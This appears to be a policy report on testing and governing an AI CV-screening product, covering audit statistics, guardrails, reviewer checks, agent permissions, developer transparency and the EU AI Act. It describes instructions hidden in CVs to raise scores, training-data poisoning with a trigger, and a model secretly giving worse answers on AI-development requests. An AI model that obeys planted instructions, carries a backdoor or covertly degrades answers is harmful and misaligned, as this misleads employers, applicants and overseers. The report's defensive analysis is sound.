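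In *Job Matching with Personalised Insights* (2026), the testing firm AIDX examined a feature of the job site JobStreet that tells users how well they fit a vacancy. AIDX copied invented profiles, changed one attribute in each copy and checked whether the advice changed. Including reworded versions, it used about 5,000 profiles. The attributes included race, gender, English proficiency and the prestige of a person's university, but not age, marital status or disability. The test might well have missed a penalty for career gaps, since illness and childcare are common reasons for them. The project took 40 working days at AIDX and four at JobStreet's parent company, SEEK, so a company that can pay an outside tester needs fairly little time from its own staff.

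These last two projects belong to the pilot's successor, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which opened in July 2025, according to its entry in the OECD's policy directory, *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). The AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) reports that the sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications in 14 sectors by May 2026. Singapore announced a scheme to accredit testing firms that same month. IMDA has also turned the lessons into voluntary guidance, the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026). Thirty applications are a tiny share of those in use, but a company starting now can at least copy a test design from its own industry.

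### How many tests are enough

Asenion treated one successful attack on SAVOS as a failure for that type of risk and stopped testing for it. If no attack succeeded, it kept testing until it could be 95% confident that the failure rate was no higher than 1%, which takes about 300 tests without a failure. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of 300 tests in a row without a failure would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

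A run of 300 tests without a failure is compatible with a failure rate close to 1%. At that rate, a product that handles 10,000 applications a month would fail nearly 100 times a month. Detecting rarer failures takes far more tests. In a guest article in the pilot's main report, Safeer Mohiuddin of the testing firm Guardrails AI writes that about 10,000 prompts would be enough to catch, with 99.99% confidence, a failure that occurs once in 10,000 times. The correct figure is about 92,000. With 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing the failure at least once is only 63%.

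These calculations also assume that the tests resemble the inputs the product will receive in use. That is reasonable for two-column layouts and foreign degrees, but not for an attacker, who tries one hidden instruction after another until something works, as the participants in the 2025 prompt-injection contest did. The software company should therefore let its testers see each score and try again, and record how many attempts they needed. Casper and Mindermann point out that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst possible behaviour.

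Comparing two groups takes more data than most people expect. Suppose the company wants to tell a wrongful rejection rate of 4% from one of 8%. It accepts a 5% chance of reporting a difference that does not exist, and wants an 80% chance of detecting one that does. The standard formula for the number of qualified applicants in each group is

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.04 × 0.96 + 0.08 × 0.92) / (0.08 − 0.04)² ≈ 550

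where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values that correspond to the 5% and the 80%.

If one in five of the 2,000 qualified applicants each month has a career gap, the software company sees 400 applicants with gaps a month and reaches 550 in about six weeks. An employer with 200 qualified applicants a year, 40 of them with a gap, would need almost 14 years. Small employers therefore cannot run this test alone. The software company can run it by pooling their data, if its contracts allow that and the employers agree on what counts as qualified. A pooled average can still hide one employer whose job descriptions cause most of the problem, so the company should also look for customers whose results differ sharply from the rest.

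Testing with matched CVs, which differ only in the gap, requires smaller samples and is the better test before release. But it measures only the difference in points. Measuring how many interviews applicants lose as a result requires real applicants and real cut-offs.

### What ordinary users reveal

NIST has piloted a way of testing applications that includes the people who use them. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes the pilot, in which five organisations submitted seven applications. The tasks were harmless stand-ins for serious risks. One application had to discuss a television series without giving away the plot, which is similar to protecting confidential information. The others planned meals for people with dietary restrictions or gave travel advice.

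Each application went through three kinds of test. The researchers sent it a fixed set of prompts, then people tried to make it break its rules, and then ordinary users worked with it and filled in a questionnaire. The table shows the scores that NIST (2025) published for three examples. The maximum score is 10, and a higher score means more risk that the answers were not valid or reliable. Scores can be compared within a row but not between applications.

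| Application | Fixed prompts | Deliberate attacks | Ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

Two of the applications scored better on fixed prompts than in the other tests, and the third scored much worse. There were only 16 fixed prompts across the three tasks, so a few unlucky questions could have had a large effect. The television guide did worst with ordinary users, who were not trying to break it. In all three examples, NIST's overall score equals the highest (worst) of the three test results, so good results in two tests do not offset a bad one in the third.

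Judging the conversations was also hard. When asked whether an application had broken its rules, the annotators could not tell in 111 of the 741 judgements that reached this question (15%). The software company should expect its recruiters to disagree about who is qualified, since even plot spoilers were difficult to judge.

The company with the CV-screening product could run a small version of the user test by giving ten recruiters the applications for a vacancy that an employer filled last year and watching how they use the ranking. Because the vacancy is already filled, the test would not affect who gets the job. The company might learn that most recruiters never scroll past the first screen. In September 2026 NIST published a manual for planning evaluations of this kind.

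### Guardrails and their side effects

When a test fails, the best remedy is usually to remove the cause. If applicants hide instructions in white text, the company can have its extractor keep only text that a human reader would see. If wedding photographs influence scores, it can remove the web search. It can then add guardrails for the problems it cannot remove.

Guardrails can introduce new errors. Testers of Changi Airport's chatbot measured how often it refused questions it should have answered. A filter that holds back any CV containing medical words would catch applicants' explanations of an illness, but also the CV of anyone who has worked in a hospital's accounts department. If those CVs wait two days for human review and the employer fills its interview slots in one, the guardrail has created a new group of wrongly rejected applicants. So after adding a guardrail, the company has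 to repeat the whole test, not only the part that failed.

A company also cannot simply reuse another product's guardrails. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance Reflections, Insights and Readiness for 2026* (2025) reports that Fourtitude, which makes a customer-service chatbot, and the testing firm Dynamo AI learned this from their own project. Their filters had to deal with subjects such as royalty and religion, and those filters would be of little use for screening CVs.

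### Checking the reviewers

Human review did most to reduce the risk in the worked example, but employers often don't know how well it works. *Fairness, bias and discrimination*, from the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO), describes an employer whose tool scores candidates green, amber or red. A red score did not formally exclude anyone. But the regulator found no evidence that the employer regularly checked the tool's decisions for accuracy or bias. The employer also did not track how often reviewers offered a job to someone with a red score, so it could not have known what share of wrongly rejected candidates they restored.

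IMDA recommends monitoring how often people override an agent and how quickly they respond. Both are easy to record, but a low override rate is hard to interpret because it could mean that reviewers defer to the agent or that the agent is nearly always right.

The software company could test the reviewers directly by writing 50 CVs for invented, well-qualified people, giving them low scores and mixing them with the real ones over a month. If reviewers restore 30 of the 50, their true restoration rate is probably between about 46% and 72%. If they restore 15, it is probably between about 19% and 44%. Fifty CVs are therefore enough to distinguish the careful reviewers in the worked example from those who defer to the machine. The employer should tell its recruiters that such checks take place, without saying which CVs are invented, and remove the invented applicants before anyone invites them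 to an interview.

If the reviewers do badly, training may help, but their working conditions are at least as likely to be the cause as a lack of training. The employer can give them fewer CVs, or hide the score until they have formed their own opinion.

### Limits on what an agent may do

An agent that can send emails or change records needs limits on its actions as well as tests of its output. Under the principle of least privilege, it has only the access its task requires. IMDA advises organisations to enforce such limits in the software where they can, because a model may not follow an instruction in its prompt but cannot use a tool it has no permission to call. The recruiting agent, for example, might be able to read the employer's calendar and propose interview times but have no access to the mailbox.

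IMDA also asks how easily someone could reverse an action. The agent can reschedule an interview it booked for the wrong day, but a rejection is harder to undo because the applicant may soon accept another job.

Dayos, a company that automates office work, sorted its internal IT requests in this way. It rated each type by how much harm a mistake could do, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests on its own, such as password resets, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a solution and an engineer approves it. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include changes to security settings. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees but gives no error rate, so readers cannot judge how safe this division of work is.

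With the same three levels, the recruiting agent could look up qualifications without approval, send invitations once a recruiter approves them, and never send rejections. The company should keep the number of approvals small, because a recruiter who has to approve 7,500 actions a month will soon approve them without reading them, and the approval step will then offer less protection than it appears to.

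Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, proposed in October 2026 that companies treat advanced models like a powerful insider who might make mistakes or be compromised, according to The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*. An authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task. The comparison is useful because most employers already have rules for powerful insiders. They give each person a separate account, log what that person does and require a second signature for important decisions. None of these controls works when an agent uses a recruiter's own account, because the log records the agent's actions as the recruiter's.

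Evidence from agents in real organisations is still scarce. Starting in August 2025, Google and three Singapore government agencies spent four months testing computer-use agents on three public-sector tasks (Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, *AI Agents*). They found efficiency gains along with security and privacy risks (Fintech News Singapore, *Singapore AI Agents Sandbox Reveals Efficiency Gains but Also Significant Risks*).

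### Monitoring, and when to stop

Once employers use the product, the software company can track average scores, the gap between groups and the override rate, and repeat its tests whenever the model changes. The number of qualified people the product rejects matters most to the company but is the hardest to measure. In the worked example, the product's 7,500 monthly rejections include 100 qualified people, or one in 75. If recruiters reread a random 300 of the rejected CVs, they will find about four qualified people.

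Such a small number varies a lot by chance. Suppose the company decides to act if an audit finds eight or more. In a normal month it has about a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the number of wrongful rejections doubles to 200, the audit should find eight on average, but about 45% of the time it will find fewer and the company will do nothing. The chance of missing the change two months in a row is about 20%. A larger audit would be more reliable, but it would take more of the recruiters' time.

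For this reason, the company should first respond to a bad audit result by running a larger audit within days. Other events justify stopping at once, such as a hidden instruction that has changed a real shortlist, or an agent that has emailed applicants without approval. The company should write down both kinds of trigger before release, when no customer is waiting for a shortlist. It should also name a person who can switch off the scoring without asking the sales department, and a deputy.

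The employers also need a plan for when the product is switched off. If they have cut recruiting staff because the product saved time, they may be unable to read 10,000 CVs themselves and will press the company to turn the scoring back on. A rehearsal for one vacancy would show how long the work takes without scores. Switching off the product also doesn't help people it has already rejected, so the company and the employers need to keep the CVs and scores for as long as data protection law allows. Recruiters can then reread the affected applications while some of the jobs are still open.

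## What should model developers provide to downstream firms, and what can they enforce?

The software company can test its own CV-screening product, but it depends on the model developer for much of what it needs to know about the model, including how the developer tested it, where it tends to fail, which settings make it safer, and when it will change or be withdrawn. The developer depends on its customers to learn what goes wrong in use. It also sets terms for these customers and has some means of enforcing them.

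### What developers publish

Barrett and colleagues treat reporting risk factors to downstream companies, for example through model cards or system cards, as a minimum step for any model developer. They accept that public documents can omit details such as security vulnerabilities, especially if auditors or information-sharing organisations can still get them. The software company would want these details too, because it needs to know which hidden instructions still work on the model.

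*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed count of what developers disclose. It scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, 36 of which concern how people use the model and what the developer does about it. Each score is for the company's flagship model in spring 2025, such as Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 or OpenAI's o3. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public sources. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 89.4% of the items. The companies could then correct or add to the record, and scores rose by almost ten points on average.

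The average final score was about 41 out of 100. On the 36 downstream indicators, the average was 17.8, and scores ranged from 7 to 33.

| Downstream topic | Average share of points |
|---|---|
| Safeguards and guidance for customers | 75% |
| Acceptable use policy | 69% |
| Rules for the model's behaviour | 67% |
| Monitoring after release | 43% |
| Who uses the model, and in which products | 29% |
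| Amount and type of use | 25% |

Developers are much more open about the rules they set for customers than about what customers do with the model. The 75% is also less impressive than it looks, because a company can earn some of these points by stating that it offers nothing. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, which lists the company's Index results item by item, gives Anthropic a point on detecting machine-generated content for acknowledging that it does not watermark text. Anthropic's point for responsible-use documentation is based on guidelines for organisations that serve minors and security advice for its programming tool, neither of which would help the software company to score CVs.

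The overall average fell from 58 in 2024, but the drop is hard to interpret because the researchers replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, made several others stricter, and had less cooperation from companies. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies it contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% a year earlier. The average score for downstream impact appears to have risen from 15% in the index's 2024 edition, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), to 29% in 2025, but only one of the seven indicators on that topic carried over.

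Individual disclosures are better evidence of a decline. OpenAI's GPT-4 system card described how classifiers and human reviewers detected misuse and how the company warned, suspended or banned repeat offenders. Wan and colleagues found far less about enforcement in the o3 system card.

The next table compares what the software company needs with what these 13 developers had published.

| What the software company needs | What developers had published | What it still has to find out |
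|---|---|---|
| Tested limits | 12 gave results on capabilities, but only two gave the code and prompts to repeat them | How accurately the model scores CVs |
| Known failure modes | Nine listed the risks they had considered, and four published test results on risks at release | Which applicants its own prompt puts at a disadvantage |
| Proof that safeguards work | Three published results | Whether they stop instructions hidden in a CV |
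| Safe settings | Anthropic and OpenAI offered guides to resisting prompt injection | Which settings suit a scoring product |
| Notice of changes | All 13 kept a change log, but at least six had no public rules on versions | How a change affects scores |

Some published results are directly useful. Bengio and colleagues plotted the prompt injection success rates that developers reported for models released between April 2024 and July 2025. The rates fell over that period, but attackers with ten attempts still succeeded about half the time. The software company can conclude that it should not rely on the model alone to ignore hidden instructions, even though the figures are more than a year old.

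The last column is not necessarily a list of failings, because a developer cannot publish an error rate for a scoring prompt it has never seen. But it could run its customers' tests for them. Suppose the software company gives the developer 500 pairs of invented CVs that differ only in a career gap. The developer could run them with the company's prompt on each new version of the model and return the score differences before release. This would cost little, because the CVs already exist and contain no personal data. The main danger is that the test CVs end up in the training data, which would make good results mean very little. None of the 13 developers disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its published tests, so the software company would need a contractual promise that the developer won't train on the CVs, and a second, private set of CVs.

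### Notice of changes and withdrawals

Besides a change log, which records what a developer has already changed, the software company needs a versioning protocol, which sets out in advance how the developer labels its versions and retires old ones. Wan and colleagues judged that Amazon, DeepSeek, Meta, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI had no adequate public versioning protocol in 2025. In 2024 Amazon had promised to notify customers of new versions of its Titan models and give them time to migrate. In 2025 it disclosed no such protocol for its Nova models, although its Bedrock platform labelled each model with its life-cycle stage.

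The length of notice a developer gives before withdrawing a model matters as much as whether it gives notice at all. The outside test of impress.ai's hiring product took four months. With two months' notice, a company with a similar product would have to either switch to a new model before testing was complete or stop scoring candidates until it was. A developer could reasonably keep old versions available for longer to customers with high-risk products and charge them for the extra cost.

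Developers sometimes change how a model behaves without notice. In June 2026 Anthropic apologised for secretly giving worse answers when people asked its Fable 5 model for help developing frontier AI models. It said it would send such requests to a weaker model, Opus 4.8, and tell the developers affected, according to *Why Anthropic Freaked Out the AI Industry This Week* (2026). A CV-screening product would probably never have triggered this restriction. But hidden degradation is a problem for anyone testing an application, because they cannot tell a deliberately bad answer from a weakness of the model. A visible refusal, or a label naming the model that answered, lets the software company record the event and rerun the CV elsewhere.

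Governments can also force a withdrawal. That same month, Anthropic halted access to a powerful model after the Trump administration declared the company's most advanced models a security risk and barred all non-US users from them, according to Good Morning America's *Anthropic halts access to powerful AI model* (2026). A European company built on such a model could have lost access even with a perfect contract with Anthropic. Its best protection is a second model, from another developer, that has already passed the same tests. This roughly doubles the cost of testing, so a small company might reasonably plan to return to a plain searchable list of CVs instead.

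### Reports from customers

Suppose the software company discovers that a new model version lowers the scores of applicants with career gaps. Anthropic's usage policy asks people to report biased, inaccurate or harmful output by email or through a button in the product. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* describes similar feedback buttons and a public form at OpenAI, which told the researchers that it published no summary of the feedback. OpenAI also received no point for a protocol on misuse incidents, which requires a developer to state how to submit a report, how quickly it will respond, and whether and when it will disclose the results. Without a public summary, the software company cannot learn whether other customers have reported the same bias.

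Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), by Jacob Pratt and Albert Tanjaya, reviewed how 13 developers document the effects of their models. It used more than 150 sources and divided the work into 19 processes, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026). It rated progress on incidents and policy violations as moderate among the leading developers and limited among the rest. Developers put more effort into collecting feedback on security than on broader safety problems. They shared some security incidents voluntarily, which speeds up threat detection, but often overlooked wider harm to users and society.

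One reason may be that security flaws are easier to demonstrate. The developer can repeat an attack and see within a minute whether a hidden instruction in a CV raises the score, whereas a bias against career gaps shows up only across hundreds of applicants. The software company may well be the only one with that evidence, but it has a reason not to report it, because the report could later be used against it in a discrimination claim. Voluntary reporting would be easier if a trusted intermediary removed company names before passing reports on. The law requires a report for some serious incidents regardless.

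Public databases collect AI incidents that reporters, researchers and others have documented. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that documented incidents are increasing, and Particle.news' *Stanford's 2026 AI Index Finds Adoption Surging* (2026) gives the Index's count for 2025 as 362. This count includes only known cases and doesn't measure risk per use. If AI use doubled in a year while incidents rose by half, incidents per use would fall by a quarter. Better reporting could also raise the count without any increase in harm.

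These databases are more useful for finding out what can go wrong than for deciding who caused it. An entry based on a news story can usually name the product and describe the harm, and may also describe how people used it. Gao and colleagues identified irresponsible or unintended use in many of the incidents they classified. But a journalist rarely has the model's version number, the system prompt or the log.

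With those records, the software company could investigate a wrongful rejection by changing one thing at a time:

- If the score recovers when someone corrects the extracted text, the text extractor is at least part of the cause.
- If the same text and prompt produce a good score on the previous model version, the model update probably contributed.
- If the score was reasonable but the employer rejected everyone below an arbitrary cut-off, the main problem is how the employer used the product.

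The company should run each comparison several times, because scores vary by chance. A small bias in the model and an employer's cut-off can together keep an applicant from getting an interview. A database that allows only one cause per incident would misrepresent such a case.

This kind of investigation is harder once a developer withdraws an old version, because nobody outside the company can rerun the CV on it. Developers could keep old versions available to investigators for a year or two after they stop selling them.

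### A list of parts

The AI bill of materials, or list of everything in a product, adapts an older practice from software, where customers use such lists to check whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. The list for the CV-screening product might look like this:

| Component | What the entry records |
|---|---|
| Model | Developer, exact version, cloud platform, date of last test |
| System prompt | Version and date of last change |
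| Fine-tuning data, if any | Source of the CVs, years covered, who made the hiring decisions |
| Text extractor | Supplier and version |
| Qualifications database | Supplier, countries covered, date of last update |
| Platform filters | Which ones are on, and at what settings |

If the supplier of the text extractor announces that one version scrambles two-column CVs, the software company can check the list in minutes to see whether and when it used that version. The employer can then ask for a review of CVs from those months. Without the list, the employer would not know that the product contained a separate text extractor.

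The list would be least complete for the model itself. Eight of the 13 developers in the Index satisfied none of the five indicators on the properties of their training data, such as its size and the languages it contains. Seven disclosed which other models theirs derived from, if any. This is useful because a weakness in one model may carry over to models built from it. For most frontier models, the software company could list the name and version but not the training data.

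Even a complete list of a product's parts would not show how they behave, so it cannot replace a test of the whole product. Bengio and colleagues describe research in which as few as 250 malicious documents in a model's training data let attackers trigger unwanted behaviour with particular prompts. An entry naming the dataset would not reveal those documents. The list would be most useful after someone discovered them, when it would help identify which products to check.

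### Terms and access

All 13 developers in the Index publish the uses they permit and prohibit. Anthropic's policy has standards for everyone, extra requirements for certain high-risk uses, and rules on when people must know they are dealing with an AI system. OpenAI told the researchers that one set of policies applies to ChatGPT, its store for custom chatbots and its API. The table combines these terms with Google's and with a comparison of eight developers by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI. The entries on fine-tuning and open weights are as of late 2025, and the rest come from the companies' disclosures earlier that year.

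| Control | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on use | Standards for all users, plus conditions for high-risk uses | One set of policies across its services | Public list of permitted and prohibited uses |
| Early access | US and UK government institutes and selected customers | US and UK government institutes | May start with trusted testers, then a small share of users |
| Models customers could fine-tune | Claude 3 Haiku, an older and smaller model | Three GPT-4.1 models and o4-mini | Five Gemini models, including 2.5 Pro |
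| Open-weight models | None listed | gpt-oss | Gemma |

Google let customers fine-tune Gemini 2.5 Pro, its model in the comparison, while Anthropic offered only a model from an earlier generation. Both companies had safety measures for fine-tuning. Anthropic's limit removes most of the risk that customers will weaken its strongest models' refusals, but a company with a good reason to fine-tune has to go elsewhere, perhaps to an open-weight model with fewer safeguards.

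Developers can also verify who their customers are. Anthropic began asking some users to prove their identity when they used certain capabilities, according to a copy of its help page in Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates* (2026). This makes it harder for someone who has lost one account to open another. It is less useful in a chain of companies. The developer or cloud platform can verify the software company, but the software company would have to verify its 500 employers. Even an honest employer can still misuse the ranking.

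Conditions for high-risk uses depend on the same chain. Suppose a developer requires a person to review every decision that affects someone's job. The software company can build the review step and write the condition into its contracts with employers, but only the employers can make sure that recruiters do the reviews. The condition is still useful because it gives the software company a strong reason to refuse a customer who asks for a button that rejects applicants in bulk.

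### How often developers enforce their terms

Anthropic's policy allows it to slow down, suspend or end a customer's access. The company is also unusually open about how often it bans accounts. Its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million bans for the first half of 2026. The table also includes figures from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) and the company's updates of August 2025 and January 2026. The appeal figures for late 2025 come from the January update, as quoted in the blog post *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*.

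| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans reversed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Bans rose almost eightfold in half a year, and the share of appeals that succeeded roughly tripled. Anthropic does not explain either change on the page. More users, more fake accounts and stricter detection could all have contributed. The higher success rate suggests that the company also banned more people by mistake, although people who appeal are probably more likely to be innocent than other banned users.

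These figures are very weak evidence about companies like the one in the example, because they combine breaches of the usage policy with breaches of the terms of service and of the rules on supported regions, and they do not separate business customers from individuals. Anthropic may have banned millions of fake consumer accounts but not one integrator for ignoring the conditions on high-risk uses. A breakdown by type of customer and type of breach would settle this without identifying anyone.

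OpenAI describes some of its bans individually. In February 2026 it reported banning accounts linked to romance scams, Chinese law enforcement and a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister, according to Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026). Such reports show what kinds of misuse a developer can detect, but not how much it misses. Child sexual abuse material is the best-documented category. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* (2026) lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC, the US clearinghouse for such material, in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic made 15,079 in the same period. The gap may reflect how many people use each company's products and how they use them. Partnership on AI concludes that the prevalence of other kinds of misuse remains unknown.

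### What monitoring cannot see

A developer can rarely tell from a single request how the model's output will be used. If the software company's product uses a model to score a CV from 0 to 100, the request looks the same whether a recruiter will read the CV carefully or never open it. In a month with 10,000 applications, the developer might receive 10,000 scoring requests and see none of the 7,500 rejections that follow.

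Serious misuse is also rare, so most alarms can be false. Suppose one request in 100,000 seeks help with a serious crime, and a classifier flags 90% of those and 0.1% of harmless requests. In a million requests, it will flag nine of the ten criminal ones and about 1,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms will be right. It helps to look for patterns across an account, because a criminal is likely to set off several alarms. But the software company sends all its employers' requests through one account. With the same 0.1% false alarm rate, that account would set off about ten false alarms a month and might look more suspicious than that of a careful criminal with their own account.

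Confidentiality limits monitoring further. OpenAI offers business customers the option of storing no data for eligible API uses, and Anthropic makes similar agreements for health data. As a result, some of the customers with the most sensitive uses leave the fewest records for a developer to search. Anthropic's newer arrangement, in which the customer keeps the logs and receives the warnings, is a sensible compromise when an employee misuses a company's account. It is much weaker when the company itself is responsible, because the warnings then go to those behind the misuse.

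Anthropic's policy also covers people who reach its models through authorised resellers, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*, a third-party summary. But this does not mean Anthropic can see what they do. If a cloud platform resells a model without sharing prompts with the developer, the developer has to rely on the platform to notice and act on breaches.

A developer can still learn something about overall use. Partnership on AI finds that companies that host their own services can track how and why people use a model without compromising privacy. If such an analysis showed that CV screening had grown from 1% to 5% of business use, the developer would have good reason to test new versions on invented CVs, and could do so without reading any particular employer's files. IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses and scored highest in the Index, told the researchers that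 they lacked information from deployers about how, and how much, people used their models. Even a willing developer may therefore need to ask for summary figures in its contracts.

### When the weights are public

None of these controls works well once a developer has published a model's weights. In the Future of Life Institute's comparison, seven of the eight developers had released the weights of at least one model, and none of those releases had safeguards designed to survive tampering. Bengio and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

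Open-weight models also limit what developers of closed models can achieve through restrictions. In November 2025 the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. A restriction on a closed model may therefore only delay access to the same ability, but even a few months can give software companies time to fix flaws before attackers can use a freely available model to find them.

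Before releasing a model's weights, a developer can remove dangerous material from the training data. Bengio and colleagues find this promising for complex abilities such as helping to develop weapons, but less so for simple ones such as writing offensive text. It would do little about bias against career gaps, because that bias does not come from a separate set of documents that the developer could delete. A developer can also offer the model through an API first, watch how people misuse it, and publish the weights only after dealing with the worst problems.

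After release, websites that host models can remove versions altered for criminal purposes, and cloud platforms can refuse to run them. Neither step deletes copies that people have already downloaded, but both make the models harder for people with little technical skill to find and use. A licence gives the developer a legal claim against a company that breaks its terms, which may deter an identifiable software company but is unlikely to deter an anonymous criminal.

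Good documentation matters more for open-weight models, because the developer cannot add safeguards later. Releasing a model's weights does not guarantee good documentation. IBM and DeepSeek both have open-weight models, but IBM scored 95 in the Index while DeepSeek received no points for safeguards and guidance for customers. Partnership on AI recommends in *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models* that developers document the effects of their models, including the applications that others build on them. It found in 2026 that guidance on such reporting was hard to put into practice for open models, and that less reporting took place as a result. A developer that does not know who has downloaded its model would have to ask hosting sites and integrators for the information, and they may have no obligation to answer.

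Open weights also have advantages for the software company. The model changes only when the company changes it, and no developer or government can withdraw a copy already on the company's computers. The company can rerun a disputed CV through the same version years later. But it has to watch for newly discovered flaws and install corrected versions itself, because the developer may have no way to contact it.

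### Developers as private regulators

One objection to strong enforcement is that it turns a few companies into regulators of their own customers. A government agency normally has to publish its rules, give reasons and allow an appeal to a court, whereas a developer can write its own terms and may also compete with the customers it polices. Anthropic, for example, defends its limits on help with AI development as a safety measure against foreign adversaries, but the limits could also hinder people who want to build a rival model.

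Anthropic's policy also allows it to agree on different restrictions with certain government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate. For ordinary customers, ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* finds no stated requirement that Anthropic give a warning or time to correct a breach before it ends access. Banned users can appeal afterwards. But if the software company lost access for five days, about 1,700 of its 10,000 monthly applications would arrive while its product could not score them, and some of the vacancies might close before it won its appeal.

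The objection is weaker where a use is plainly criminal. Nobody expects a developer to wait for a court before stopping someone from producing child sexual abuse material, and no public body could act as quickly. A supplier can also usually choose its customers, and a company that dislikes one developer's terms can go to another developer. The company's options are limited, though, because changing models means repeating the tests, and only a few developers make the strongest models.

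Leaving developers to decide what counts as fair hiring is harder to justify, because they know little about the jobs and have no special authority to balance the interests of employers and applicants. They could still require conditions that are easy to check, such as a documented bias test and a named person who can switch the product off. They should also match the penalty to the breach. If one employer misuses the CV-screening product, the developer could tell the software company which requests prompted the concern and give it 48 hours to block that employer before cutting off the other 499 employers as well.

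## How does the law divide duties along the chain?

A developer's terms bind only the companies that accept them, and the developer can rewrite them. Legislation can bind every company in the chain, even those with no contract between them. The EU's AI Act, the fullest attempt to do this, gives separate duties to providers of general-purpose models, providers of high-risk systems and deployers of those systems. Its rules for recruitment products do not apply yet, and the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed several of them in July 2026.

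### What the model developer owes the software company

Article 53 of the Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to give documentation to companies that intend to build the model into their own systems. The documentation must enable those companies to understand what the model can and cannot do, and to meet their own legal duties. An annex sets the minimum contents, which include the tasks the model is suited to, its acceptable use policy, the format and maximum size of its inputs, and the type and origin of its training data. The duty has applied since August 2025. Developers that publish a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the model is advanced enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

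The company behind the CV-screening product could learn from this documentation how long a CV the model accepts and whether the developer permits its use in hiring. But the list does not require the developer to report how the model treats applicants with career gaps. Gardhouse and colleagues consider the required disclosures insufficient, because the software company has to help employers interpret scores and notice failures, and both require detailed knowledge of the model.

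Developers of models with systemic risk have further duties, and a voluntary code of practice explains how to meet them. By mid-2026, 24 model providers had signed it, although Meta had refused. Signatories must always assess four risks from these models: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Unfair hiring is not among them, so a developer that follows the code may never test for it.

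### What the software company and the employer must do

Because the CV-screening product is high-risk, both the software company and the employer have duties, even if a recruiter is involved. The law firm Arthur Cox points out that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human oversight is a requirement of the high-risk rules and doesn't exempt a system from them.

The table shows how the main duties would fall in the example.

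| Task | Software company (provider) | Employer (deployer) |
|---|---|---|
| Managing risk | Runs a continuous process for as long as the product is in use | Follows the instructions for use |
| Accuracy | Tests the product and declares its accuracy in the instructions | Makes sure that any input data it controls is relevant and representative |
| Human oversight | Designs the product so that people can understand, override and stop it | Assigns competent people with training, authority and support |
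| Records | Writes technical documentation and builds in automatic logs | Keeps the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Telling others | Registers the product in an EU database | Tells applicants that it uses the product |
| Problems in use | Monitors the product, corrects it and reports serious incidents | Monitors its use, suspends it if it poses a risk and informs the provider |

The provider of a recruitment product assesses its own compliance, and no outsider has to test the product first. Technical standards will help, but Gardhouse and colleagues note that the accuracy standard describes metrics and methods without setting a threshold. The software company would therefore choose its own limit for wrongful rejections, such as the 2.5% used earlier, and an authority might judge only afterwards whether that limit was good enough.

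They also find a gap in the rules on oversight. The provider has to design oversight measures and explain them, but the deployer's general duty to follow instructions does not clearly require it to set up complex measures. If the software company instructs employers to reread one in five rejected CVs, an employer that rereads none seems to be in breach. It is harder to challenge an employer whose recruiter spends four seconds on each of those CVs, because the Act sets no minimum time. The company can narrow this gap with specific instructions, for example by stating how many CVs one person can properly review in an hour.

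Article 27 requires some deployers to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. They must describe whom the system may affect, how it could harm those people and what they will do about it. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of systems for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. A city council that buys the CV-screening product would have to make this assessment, but an ordinary private employer would not, even though the product can harm job applicants in the same way at both. The 2026 changes let deployers reuse parts of a data protection assessment and require the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees AI, to produce a questionnaire for deployers.

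A new Article 4a also allows providers and deployers to process sensitive personal data, such as health records, when this is strictly necessary to detect or correct bias and invented or anonymised data would not work. They must delete the sensitive data afterwards and may not pass it to anyone else. The ban on sharing is a problem for the CV-screening product, because most employers have too few applicants to test for bias on their own. On its wording, it seems to prevent them from sending the software company records that show which career gaps were due to illness. Each employer could instead count the wrongful rejections in each group and send only the totals, as long as the groups are large enough to hide individuals.

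### Reporting discrimination as an incident

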